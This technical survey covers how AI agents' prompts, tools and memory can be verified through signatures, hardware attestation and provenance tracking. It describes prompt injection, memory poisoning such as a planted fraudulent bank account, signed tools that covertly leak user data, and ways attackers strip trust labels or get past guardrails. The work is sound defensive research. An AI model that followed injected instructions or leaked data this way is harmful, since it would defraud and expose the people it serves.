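A signing scheme may still be in use when its algorithm is no longer secure. A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with most of today's signature algorithms. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published signature standards designed to withstand such attacks.

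Metere's software and the basic version of Zhou's design use the Ed25519 signature algorithm, and MCPS uses ECDSA P-256. Neither algorithm is in the newer standards, so publishers who adopt these schemes should expect to replace the algorithm eventually.

To change algorithms, publishers have to re-sign every version still in use, and harnesses have to accept the new keys and then refuse the old ones. A harness that continues to accept both is only as safe as the weaker algorithm, much as updated PCs remained exposed while they accepted old bootloaders. Zhou's design allows the algorithms to be replaced, and Zhou built it with two different sets. Sharif's draft leaves alternatives to future versions of MCPS. It includes a defence against an intruder who removes the security features during negotiation, but that defence is a P-256 signature and would fail if P-256 were broken.

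Pinned digests would help during such a change because they depend on a hash function, not on the signature algorithm. A harness that recorded a skill's digest while the old signature was still reliable could keep loading that exact skill and refuse altered copies. It could not safely accept an update until the publisher signed it with the new algorithm.

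## Can hardware attest to what is in an agent's context?

A pinned digest or a signature helps a remote customer only if the machine that checks it reports the result correctly. Hardware attestation can provide some assurance of this. In the published designs that use protected hardware, the hardware identifies a program, as a SEV-SNP report does, and a verifier has to trust that program to hash the agent's content correctly. The designs differ mainly in which content they cover.

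### Omega's chain of measurements

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine and connects that machine to a protected Nvidia graphics processor. Omega covers more of an agent than any other design discussed here. It uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels. A small program called the trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The middle level contains the platform, which isolates the agents from one another, and the orchestrator, which launches them and checks their tool calls. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, so they cannot alter the monitor's records.

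The measurements build up in this order:

1. AMD's Secure Processor measures the trusted monitor as the virtual machine launches.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform. A virtual TPM inside the monitor records both digests, and startup continues only if they match reference values stored in the monitor. The virtual TPM also records the orchestrator.
3. The platform checks the graphics processor's own attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to it.
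4. When a user first runs an application, Omega fetches the agent's code, the language model, any extra weights that customise the model, and the agent provider's policy from a registry. Its attestation service hashes each one.
5. After each task, the service hashes the user's input, the user's own policy and the result.

In the sample application, a coordinator agent fetches market data and passes it to an analyst agent. The coordinator's code contains a prompt template and fills it in with the user's request and a list of available tools and agents. The digest of the code therefore covers the template, and the digest of the input covers the request.

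It is less clear whether attestation covers the tool list. Bodea and colleagues name "tool attestation" as their defence against poisoned tool descriptions, and did not test such attacks because they consider them prevented by design. However, their account of the attestation protocol does not list tool descriptions among the items the service hashes. The market data enters the context during the task, so a startup check cannot cover it. For tool use, Omega relies on a policy that limits the coordinator to the market data function and on a log of the agent's actions.

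### Differential attestation

Attesting everything for every request would be slow. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds on average, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the user's input and the result added about 0.2 seconds. Differential attestation avoids most of this work by reusing the measurements of parts that have not changed.

The user attests the platform once, through a signed SEV-SNP report that also covers the graphics processor's report and the key for an encrypted channel. For each request, the user sends a fresh nonce and receives the result with a short report. This short report combines the stored digests of the code, model and provider's policy with new digests of the input, the user's policy and the result.

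At the average times above, ten requests to the same agent would need about 27.5 seconds of attestation, compared with 257 seconds if Omega attested everything each time. The saving depends on the stored digests remaining accurate. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after Omega validates it, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

Omega's protocol was also checked with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. This proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the configuration the request required. The proof holds even if an attacker can read, alter and drop any network message, but it assumes that the hardware attestation and the connection to the registry are secure. It covers only the protocol's design, so a fault in Omega's code could still break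 this guarantee.

The performance tests ran without the measured startup and without the privilege-level isolation, which the prototype did not yet have. Each agent turn in Omega took on average 36 percent longer than in an ordinary container and 7 percent longer than in an ordinary virtual machine. Omega was 5 to 20 percent faster than giving each agent its own protected virtual machine, partly because it started agents about 181 times faster. These figures leave out the time spent calculating measurements. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate small test that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent.

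*AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) describes a related design for devices outside the data centre. It puts the agent's runtime, the model and third-party applications in separate areas of an Arm processor, each with its own attestation report. The reported overhead is below 5.15 percent.

### A measured guardrail around a private agent

A user of Omega can compare a digest of the agent's code with an expected one. But many developers would rather keep their agents private because the prompts are valuable. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives these developers a way to show that a public guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages and actions, was running.

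The developer puts the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a protected area on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's system measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper accepts the developer's agent only after this measurement, as a secret input that nobody measures. All of the agent's messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper. For each response, the user can obtain a signed report containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the user's message and the response.

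A user can verify from this report which guardrail screened the response, but not which agent wrote it. Suppose one developer tells an agent to give cautious financial advice, and another tells an agent to promote a particular digital token. If both use the same wrapper, their reports contain the same measurement.

In one version of the implementation, the agent can offer a report without being asked, but that report leaves out the user's message, so it does not show which question the response answered. The agent's model and the content filter, Llama Guard 3, also ran on outside companies' servers. Amazon's system measured the code that called the filter but not the filter itself, so a verifier would have to trust the outside company to run the right filter.

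Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. The protected version took 25 to 38 percent longer to screen and generate responses, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

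The guardrail was much less reliable than the evidence that it ran. Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of the unsafe messages in the test. A malicious developer could also study the public guardrail and write prompts that get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only prompt text that cannot execute. They also warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

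### Comparing configurations without hardware

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) check some of the content that the guardrail design leaves private. They simulated eight organisations whose agents do university office work, such as admissions and financial aid. Before an agent's model receives a request, a program compares the model, a web search tool and a SHA-256 digest of the system prompt with values recorded when the agent was set up. If any differs, the program refuses the request.

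The researchers tested each attack with five language models, five wordings and three repetitions, for up to 75 trials per case:

| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without this check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A tampered search tool | 81% | 100% |
| A tampered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack failed only when a model happened to refuse it. The substitute model worked normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change. The check stopped every search-tool attack, but the improvement is within the 10 to 25 points by which unrelated results varied between runs. The check identifies the tool by its module and function names, so a malicious edit that kept both names could pass. Prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive in data the agent reads, succeeded about half the time with or without the check, because the injection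 leaves the system prompt unchanged.

In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the checks are comparisons and hashes within a single process, and they produce no signed report. The researchers did not measure the program files, the container or the host. They argue that a signature would add nothing in the simulation, because no separate, untrusted party makes the measurement. The check also runs only once, when a request first enters the simulated network, so it does not check agents that the request reaches later.

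The results therefore show only that the comparison works when the process doing it can be trusted. The researchers have also released a software package that works between organisations, but the test results do not come from it. The calling agent's host signs a report of its current model, tools and prompt, and the receiving organisation compares the report with an approved record. A compromised host could still sign a false report, and Nguyen and Husain suggest adding a TPM or a TEE to close that gap.

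### Agents that call a hosted model

Many agents run their harness on one company's computer and send the context to a model on another's. The hardware running the harness can provide evidence of what the harness sends, but not of what the company running the model does with it. Zhou notes that protected hardware is usually unavailable for models that customers reach through a cloud service.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses half of this problem. It assumes that the model company behaves correctly and treats the operator of the harness as the possible attacker. In its framework, VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify the output of each. A digest of the document is the agent's identifier.

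They considered several kinds of proof and found that none was sufficient by itself for agents of this type:

- A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without any trusted hardware. In their comparison, one took about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.
- A TEE suits a model that runs locally. For a hosted model, the model company would have to adopt it and give customers the evidence.
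- A group of computers can repeat the computation and compare results, but this multiplies the cost and requires the same output every time.
- A TEE proxy relays messages between the harness and the model company and signs a record of them. It adds only about 1 to 20 percent to the response time, but it handles private prompts and account keys in readable form.

VET lets developers combine methods. For messages that contain secrets, Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs, in which the harness's operator and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the model company. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the operator can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange. The operator can later reveal chosen parts of the exchange, and a verifier checks them against the signed commitment.

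This evidence is unusually direct because the request contains the context. The signed exchange covers the text the model company received, including anything added to the conversation after startup. But if the operator hides a private prompt, the verifier cannot check its contents.

The first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as an ordinary request. By the 32nd message, the ratio was 1.9 to 7.9, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The researchers also built a trading agent that uses a TEE proxy for public market data and Web Proofs for its model. A decision took 5.8 seconds, or 4.2 seconds when the model's messages also went through a proxy. That delay matters little for an agent that trades occasionally.

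The notary must be honest and keep its signing key safe. The scheme does not protect against replay. An operator could also run the agent several times and publish only the answer it prefers, along with a valid proof.

VET's assumption about the model company matters because the signed exchange would look normal even if the company secretly switched to a cheaper model or added its own instructions. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the requests and responses of hosted models, states that it does not prove that there were no hidden prompts or that particular model weights were used. Zhou suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, which gives approximate evidence if the verifier has access to that model.

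*FlashProve-Next* (2026) returns to cryptographic proofs, aiming to let anyone with an ordinary computer verify that a response came from the weights and hidden prompts the model company had committed to, without revealing the prompts. It tolerates a small share of incorrect computation, below a public threshold. The company would have to produce the proof, so a customer could not obtain one without its cooperation.

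### Evidence about tool calls

Evidence about the machine does little to establish what an agent can do with it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that organisations also need to verify which tools an agent can use and what data it can reach. Confidential MCP provides some of the evidence they need. Siddique (2026) describes it in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation.

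The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway inside a TEE instead of directly to the tools. The gateway compares each call with a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The hardware attestation includes a digest of the policy, taken before any call goes through, so an outsider can confirm that the gateway applied the approved rules. The gateway also adds every call and decision to a protected log. By default it signs one record per session, but an operator can set it to sign one per call.

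Suppose a company's policy lets an agent read invoices but not pay them. An auditor could confirm that the gateway loaded this policy and blocked an attempted payment. But the auditor would not know what instruction led to the attempt, because the record does not cover the agent's prompt or model. If the agent called the payment tool without going through the gateway, the gateway would have no record of the call.

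According to Siddique, the evidence does not show that the policy is good, and it does not remove the risk of hardware flaws or side-channel leaks. It also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine, which Siddique says matters because of TEE.fail. The record covers only the gateway, so a tool server could return false data in response to an approved call. Extending attestation to the tool server is planned.

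The software is a developer preview. Its verifiers have correctly checked genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware in two commercial clouds, but its developers have not yet validated the TPM version in the same way. The software can also run without protected hardware, in which case a customer would have to trust the operator again.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes another approach, which is to attest whether an agent's observed actions fit its assigned job. This could detect some effects of a bad instruction without identifying the instruction.

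### What each design covers

| Design | What it measures or records | Who does this | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, by Bodea and colleagues | The platform, agent code, model, policies, user's input and result | AMD's processor for the monitor; mostly Omega's own software for the rest | Platform at startup; code, model and provider's policy at first use; input, user's policy and result for each request | Tool replies; changes after measurement; apparently tool descriptions |
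| Guardrail proof, by Jin and colleagues | The public wrapper and guardrail; the response and, in one version, the user's message | Amazon's system for the wrapper; the wrapper for the messages | Wrapper at loading; messages with each report | The agent, its prompt and any hosted model |
| ATI simulation, by Nguyen and Husain | The model, one tool's names and a digest of the system prompt | A program in the same process | Once, when a request enters the network | The host, the program files and agents reached later |
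| VET with Web Proofs, by Grigor and colleagues | Messages to and from the hosted model | The operator and a notary together | During each model call | The model company's conduct; concealed text; runs the operator does not publish |
| Confidential MCP, described by Siddique | The gateway, its policy, and tool calls with the decision on each | The hardware for the gateway and policy; the gateway for the calls | Policy before the first call; calls as they happen | The agent's prompt and model; the tool servers |

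Combining designs would cover more. For example, an agent in Omega could send its tool calls through an attested gateway. A verifier would then need evidence that the reports from Omega and the gateway concern the same agent and session. Otherwise an operator could combine genuine reports from different agents or sessions, as in a relay attack.

### Who can supply the expected digest?

A firmware maker can publish reference values because thousands of machines load the same bytes, but prompts are less stable. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the hash of the system prompt as a typical identifier for a deployed agent, but gives its lifetime as a single session or task. A model's digest, by contrast, stays the same until somebody retrains the model.

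A developer who wants to keep a prompt private can publish its digest and withhold the text. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar method for private inputs. Software in a protected area hashes each party's input before the computation, then ties these digests, the model's digest and a fixed system prompt to the output. According to the paper, the hashes reveal nothing about the private text, but this is true only if nobody can guess the text. Someone who suspects that a developer uses one of ten well-known prompts can hash all ten and look for a match. Including a secret random value in the hash prevents this.

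If a customer cannot read the prompt, they can use its digest only to detect changes, unless someone they trust, such as an auditor, reads the prompt and endorses the digest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of attestation evidence depends on how current the list of expected values is.

Personalised prompts multiply the number of expected values. If a bank's agent has a prompt that includes the customer's name and the date, the bank would need 3.65 million digests a year for 10,000 customers, each valid for one day. If the software hashes the template separately, an auditor can endorse one digest for everyone, and each customer can check the digest of their own details. Omega's measurements allow a similar division, since the template is part of the agent's code and users know what they typed. Its policies can also be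 divided this way, since agent providers write them with blanks for users to fill in.

As with separately signed files, pieces that each pass verification may be unsafe together. A customer could enter an instruction in the field for their name, and both digests would still match. The verifier therefore also has to trust the program that joins the pieces and whatever limits it places on each field.

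Some content, such as the output of a startup command or a tool list that depends on the user's permissions, does not exist until the session begins, so nobody can publish a digest of it in advance. A publisher can instead provide a digest of the program that assembles the context. VET's identity document includes a digest of the function that builds each request to the model. If the operator reveals the inputs, a verifier can check that the request is consistent with that function.

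Verifiers also need a common way to express these values. In a draft that expired in August 2026, Messous (2026) points out that the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard format for attestation evidence defines no fields specific to AI, and proposes some. A draft by Tsyrulnikov defines a signed receipt for a single model response, containing the model's identity and digests of the input and output. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of whole conversations, including tool calls. After an agent had acted, investigators could use such a record to find out what it had read, even where nobody could have supplied an expected digest beforehand.

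## How can memory that changes between sessions be verified?

Saved memory is meant to change, so a fixed expected digest cannot verify it. The harness can detect edits made between sessions by recording a new digest after each write, but it will accept anything the agent has written.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. On Monday, it reads a web page where a fraudster has posted a false bank account number for a supplier, Harlow Paper. The agent saves and signs a note that Harlow's account number is 4417, and the harness records the new digest. On Thursday, a user asks the agent to pay Harlow's latest invoice. The note passes the signature and digest checks, so the agent pays the fraudster. The web page is no longer in the context, and nothing in the note shows where the number came from.

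To prevent this payment, the harness would have to keep evidence of each note's origin and limit what a note of doubtful origin can affect.

### Recording what each note came from

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe a memory store that keeps such a record. They assume the attacker knows the whole design and controls at least one source the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, but cannot alter the harness, steal a signing key or tamper with the model.

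When the agent saves an entry, the software records who wrote it, a digest of the source data, and which earlier entries, called its parents, were in the context at the time. The writer signs this record together with the content, so changing the entry's stated origin later would invalidate the signature.

Each entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The software then applies one rule:

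level of new entry = highest level among parents whose weight exceeds τ

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link along the way has a weight above τ, a threshold the operator chooses.

In the invoice example, the web page enters the store at level 3 and the note inherits that level. On Thursday, the agent can still read the note and answer questions about Harlow. But when it tries to make a payment, a gate outside the model checks the labels on the entries that supplied the payment details. Depending on the operator's policy, the gate refuses the payment, asks the user, or removes the untrusted text and has the agent try again. The gate can also replace the account number with one from a trusted source, such as an authenticated bill.

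The main tests of MemLineage used scripts in place of a language model. All three scripted attacks succeeded against an undefended memory. Signatures alone stopped the attack that planted entries under an unregistered key, but not the two in which the agent's own key had signed the entry. MemLineage stopped all three. Because the scripts fix the model's behavior in advance, these results confirm the design's logic but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

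A smaller test used commercial models. In one session, the agent summarised an untrusted document from a vendor, and in the next it recalled the summary. Without a defence, one model made an unauthorised tool call in 5 of 20 trials and another in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, no such call from either model went through. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first model with MemLineage still allows a failure rate of up to 16 percent. A third model never attempted the call, with or without the defence.

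Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents, with an agent they had deliberately made easy to deceive. The attack succeeded in all six tasks without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When the gate refused bad payments, the agent finished the user's task in two of the six cases. When the gate replaced the attacker's values instead, the agent finished four. However, the test setup specified which bill the gate should trust, and a real deployment would have to establish that itself.

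The checks add little delay. Verifying an entry took about 0.08 milliseconds and writing one about 0.2 milliseconds.

### Keeping untrusted text from the planning model

MemLineage lets the model read an untrusted note and then checks what the model tries to do. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) withholds the note from the model that plans the work. It assumes that an attacker can control anything the agent obtains from outside, including web pages, files and tool outputs. The system trusts only what the user types and exact values that somebody has approved.

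PerMIT stores memory in blocks that never change once written, each labeled with its source. It also divides the work between two models. A quarantined model can read untrusted blocks but cannot use tools. The planning model can use tools but receives untrusted text only as a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. If the planning model passes a handle to a tool, the harness pauses and shows the exact text, its source and the user's request for approval. Approval leaves the untrusted original unchanged and creates a new block, which the harness labels as confirmed for that tool.

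On Thursday, the planning model would receive a handle for Harlow's account number and pass it to the payment tool. The user would then see the number 4417, marked as untrusted, and could compare it with the invoice before deciding.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement:

- **Action Integrity** means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed, or one the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool.
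- **Reasoning Integrity** compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted memory. If the screens shown to the user and the user's decisions are identical in both runs, the planning model behaves identically too.

The second theorem means that untrusted memory can affect the planning model only through what the harness displays, all of which it logs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepts both proofs, which cover a single user and runs of any length. The theorems assume that labels reflect the true source, that blocks never change and that the screen shows the real text. Action Integrity also assumes that users approve only values they want the tool to use.

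The proofs apply to a mathematical description of the interface, which a program may not match. Jiang and colleagues found an example in a rival defence that was supposed to block outgoing email once a session had read untrusted content. With one model, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations. The email search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing email read a different one. The old shims had a similar fault, in which two checks read the length of a signature from different places.

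### Protecting the stored history

Neither design defends against someone who controls the machine that holds the memory. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and treats the cloud provider, its administrators and the memory service's own staff as possible attackers. It divides a memory system into five layers: storage, extraction of facts from raw text, consolidation of older memories, retrieval, and access control. All five run inside a TEE, which in the prototype is a SEV-SNP virtual machine.

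The launch digest covers the software but not the memory it later reads from disk, so the software has to check that memory itself. It encrypts files in small blocks and arranges the blocks' digests in a Merkle tree. Each value in the tree is a digest of the values below it, so the root, the single value at the top, changes if any block changes. If the provider restores last week's files, they will still decrypt correctly, but their root will be out of date. To detect this, MemTrust either keeps the current root in secure storage that the provider cannot rewrite or ties it to a counter that can only go up. The description of the prototype does not specify which method it uses.

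The attested measurement includes the access rules, so an administrator cannot change them without detection. Every access request goes into a log in which each record depends on the digest of the previous one. The software periodically publishes the latest digest somewhere the provider does not control.

MemTrust would protect the Harlow note from the cloud provider, but it would also preserve the false account number. The evaluation measured overhead and discussed possible attacks but did not test poisoned content. On a workload of 10,000 documents, 50,000 emails and a million stored facts, the overhead was below 20 percent. Hiding which entries a search reads adds more overhead, since running one decoy for every real search doubles the computation. Users also have to trust AMD's hardware, the operating system inside the virtual machine and MemTrust's own code.

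Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, protect the sequence of events that produced the agent's context. After each tool call, the software updates a running digest:

new = H(old, signature on the request, result)

Checking memory against a chain of signed requests is close to the extend rule in measured boot. If somebody inserts a line claiming that the user is an administrator, no signed request accounts for that line and the chain fails verification. Each context belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else can update it. Requests also carry a sequence number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old request.

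The same design also signs prompts. Each prompt includes the text and signature of both the user's original request and its parent, the prompt that led to it. A new prompt may do only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all permit. Rajagopalan and Rao prove four consequences: permissions never grow along the chain of prompts, a prohibition applies to every later prompt, the chain cannot exceed a set length, and no combination of tools can get around a prohibition in the original request.

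Rajagopalan and Rao call this guarantee deterministic because it holds whatever the model outputs. It covers whether an action complies with the policy, but not whether the user wanted it or whether an agent is misusing its legitimate permissions. In the invoice example, the agent fetched the web page through a permitted, signed request, so the false number is a valid link in the chain. The policy would stop the payment only if it listed the accounts the agent may pay. Rajagopalan and Rao regard the need to write good policies as the main limitation of their approach.

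The paper assumes an attacker who can plant instructions in documents, tool replies and shared databases, but cannot break the cryptography, take over the registry of agents or compromise the model's provider. It reports detecting every attack across six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8 percent overhead. These figures are hard to assess because the paper describes a representative attack for each category but does not give the number of attacks run, and it leaves the full evaluation to later appendices.

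### Missing and outdated entries

An attacker might remove a note instead of changing it. Suppose the agent had also saved a warning that fraudsters were impersonating Harlow. If each note has only its own signature, the remaining notes still pass verification after the attacker deletes the warning.

MemLineage makes deletions visible by recording every entry in a log built as a Merkle tree. Deleting an entry adds another record that identifies it and gives the reason. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, a missing result breaks the chain, and MemTrust's tree would likewise expose a missing block. PerMIT is weaker here because the planning model can delete its owner's trusted blocks without approval. Hidden untrusted text cannot steer that choice, but the model could still delete a warning by mistake, and the owner would have to notice the deletion in the audit log.

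Rollback is harder to detect because a restored older log or chain is still internally consistent. A verifier can tell that it is old only by comparing it with a newer value kept somewhere the attacker cannot reach. Of the four designs, only MemTrust provides this check for a whole memory store. MemLineage keeps the root of its log on the machine that runs the agent, and its threat model excludes an attacker who controls that machine. PerMIT assumes that stored blocks do not change. Rajagopalan and Rao's sequence numbers reveal when an old request is reused in a current context, but the paper does not discuss an operator who restores the entire context along with its old number.

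Someone could also leave a source out of an entry's record. MemLineage treats an entry with no recorded parent as trusted, so if the software failed to link the Harlow note to the web page, the gate would let the payment through. By default, the software lists everything from the latest retrieval as a parent of the next entry, which handles the usual case. In the researchers' test, the gate let through an entry that had no declared parent and followed no retrieval.

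A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action that depends on a parentless entry. This closed the gap but also blocked one of four legitimate workflows, where the user had directly told the agent to remember an instruction. The user would have to confirm that instruction again or link it to a trusted source.

### Summaries that mix sources

Agents condense their memories to save space. An agent might summarize ten reliable invoices and one malicious web page together, and it would sign the summary as a single entry.

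MemLineage's simplest method gives every source in the context a weight of 1, so a single untrusted source marks the whole summary as untrusted. This is cautious, but it also marks summaries that the untrusted source barely influenced. A second method asks another language model to estimate each source's influence. That reduces the excess marking but can lose the label after several rewrites. In one of the researchers' scripted cases, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each rewrite:

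| Rewrite | Weight of the link | Still untrusted if τ = 0.1? | If τ = 0.3? | If τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

A higher threshold gives less protection, because text loses its label once its estimated influence falls below the threshold. At 0.3, the note loses its label on the fifth rewrite, even if the false account number is still intact. An attacker can remove the label in one step by surrounding the hostile text with enough trusted material. These weights came from a script, and Ouyang and Hou have not measured how a real model would score such summaries.

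Labels also have to be precise enough for the agent to remain useful. Across 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that refused any action with untrusted text in the context blocked all 13. A rule that checked where each detail came from rejected all 13 of the attacker's values and still allowed nine of the actions to complete.

PerMIT avoids estimating influence by treating any summary the quarantined model writes as untrusted, and someone must approve the summary itself before the planning model can read it. MemTrust writes its summaries inside the TEE, where the provider cannot interfere, but it has no rule for passing a source's trust level on to the summary. Rajagopalan and Rao's chain preserves the order of events but does not record which results influenced a particular summary.

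### Wrong approvals

PerMIT depends on the user's approval decisions, and a user in a hurry might approve 4417. Action Integrity would still hold formally, because the theorem assumes the approval was sound. The agent could use the number with the payment tool again without asking, since an approval covers a value and a tool but not the supplier, the amount or the date. Separately approved values can also be harmful in combination. A user might approve an address for one email and a confidential paragraph for another, and the agent could then send that paragraph to that address.

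A language model can make the decision instead of a person. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious email plants an instruction in the agent's memory to send private data to the attacker. A later conversation about a sensitive subject activates the instruction. With four main models, attacks on undefended memory systems succeeded up to 80 percent of the time. No attacks succeeded against PerMIT when a language model made the decisions.

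But when PerMIT's gate approved everything, attacks still succeeded only 0 to 10 percent of the time. Most attacks therefore failed before a model had to judge them, so the test gives limited evidence of how well language models make these decisions. The models also rejected 8 to 32 percent of harmless requests. For one agent, the average score on ordinary memory tasks fell from 91 percent with ideal decisions to 71 percent when a small model made them. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested PerMIT against attackers who tailor their text to a live verifier.

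PerMIT also has a version for shared memory. In the main configuration, ten different users must approve an entry before others can use it without checking. A rejection freezes the entry and sends it to a panel of up to 31 users, 20 of whom must accept it. Suppose the attacker controls two identities and each honest reviewer has at least a 60 percent chance of catching a poisoned entry. The entry passes without a dispute only if eight honest reviewers all miss it, and the chance of that is at most 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 percent. Including the chance that a panel wrongly clears the entry, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 0.9 percent per attempt.

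The risk is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model might. In trials with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries reached shared status, but individual agents may still have accepted some of them.

MemLineage does not treat a signature as approval of an entry's sources. In its two-session test, a summary saved under the user's own key kept its untrusted label. But if the operator configures the gate to ask the user, the outcome depends on the user's answer, and Ouyang and Hou did not test how well people respond. MemTrust controls who may read or write a memory, and does not require anyone to judge its content. Rajagopalan and Rao's software can require a signed record of approval before a tool runs. The record is evidence that somebody approved the step, but not that the decision was correct.

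## What can still go wrong when every startup check passes?

An agent can do harm during a session even if every digest matched and every signature was valid at startup. The publisher of an approved tool may have hidden something harmful in it. Approved text may send the agent to a web page that nobody checked, and the program behind a tool may change after startup. Researchers demonstrated all of these problems in 2026 and have also published defences, but most of the defences depend on strict assumptions.

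### Signed tools that leak data

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested signatures that cover a tool's entire program as well as its definition. They wrote and signed tools that did their advertised jobs but each contained a hidden routine that leaked the user's data.

One of these tools reads PDF files using an outside text-recognition service. The user's policy lets the service receive finance documents but not personnel documents. When the agent gives the tool a salary sheet, the tool keeps a copy in memory. Later, the agent asks it to send an invoice to the service, and the tool adds the salary sheet to that request. The signature is valid and the destination is on the permitted list, but the service receives a personnel document, which the policy forbids.

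The tool can do this because a harness usually starts a local tool once and keeps it running for the whole session. A tool can also leak some data without keeping anything between calls. If a single call gives it both an invoice and a salary sheet, it can copy the sheet into a request that should contain only the invoice.

Aun and colleagues ran the text-recognition tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can use. With its kernel-level controls on, it blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address. But the tool still leaked the salary data in all three trials of each of the program's seven configurations. The researchers do not call this a fault in MCPGuard-Dynamic, because it controls where a tool can send data and is not designed to control which data the tool sends.

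The researchers also had a language model write malicious versions of a note-reading tool, and 91 of these worked without any defence. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. Because they chose which kinds to generate, these numbers do not show how common each kind is in practice.

Inspecting tools before approving them caught only some of the problems. After the researchers disguised the code of 52 malicious releases they had written by hand, a code scan flagged just one. A trial of three calls flagged 28, but it missed some tools that stay inactive at first or wait for a particular document.

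### Giving each copy less data

The researchers' remedy, germline execution, does not try to recognise malicious code. It limits the data that the code receives. The host starts each tool in a clean process, which loads the program but never receives user data. Each call then goes through these steps:

1. A planning step groups the call's destinations by the items each may receive under the user's policy. The agent counts as a destination for the tool's answer.
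2. The clean process makes a temporary copy of itself for each group, and the copy receives only the items that group may have.
3. A trusted program called the broker delivers a request only if it comes from the copy assigned to that destination.
4. The broker shuts down each copy when it has finished.

If a call includes an invoice and a salary sheet, one copy of the tool receives only the invoice and can contact the text-recognition service. Another copy receives both documents and can answer the agent, but the broker never delivers its requests to the service and only compares them with the first copy's. If the requests differ, the broker can rerun the tool under controlled conditions to find out whether the salary sheet caused the difference.

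Some tools need to keep information between calls. The broker stores this information in separate compartments, and it gives a compartment to a copy of a tool only if all of that copy's destinations are allowed to receive the contents.

Aun and colleagues prove that, for every signed tool, the requests a destination receives depend only on the following inputs:

requests = F(public details of the call, permitted items, permitted stored state, clock and random seed, permitted replies)

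The function F depends on the tool's code, which may be malicious. But the salary sheet is not an input to F, so even malicious code cannot make the requests depend on it.

The planning step uses the destinations listed in the tool's signed manifest rather than the ones the tool contacts. The researchers also tried making a copy only when the tool contacted a destination. A malicious tool could then leak one bit per call by choosing whether to make contact, and the outside service recovered a 64-bit secret over 64 calls. When the planning step used the listed destinations, the service obtained no information.

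The main test had 51 attack cases, each run three times:

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Labels and limits, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy for each call, holding all the call's items | 9 (5.9%) |
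| Germline execution | 0 |

The fifth defence is germline execution without the division by destination, so its nine leaks show what that division adds. The researchers put a random marker in each protected item and searched for the markers, including several encoded forms, in everything the destinations received, so the zero means only that this search detected no leak.

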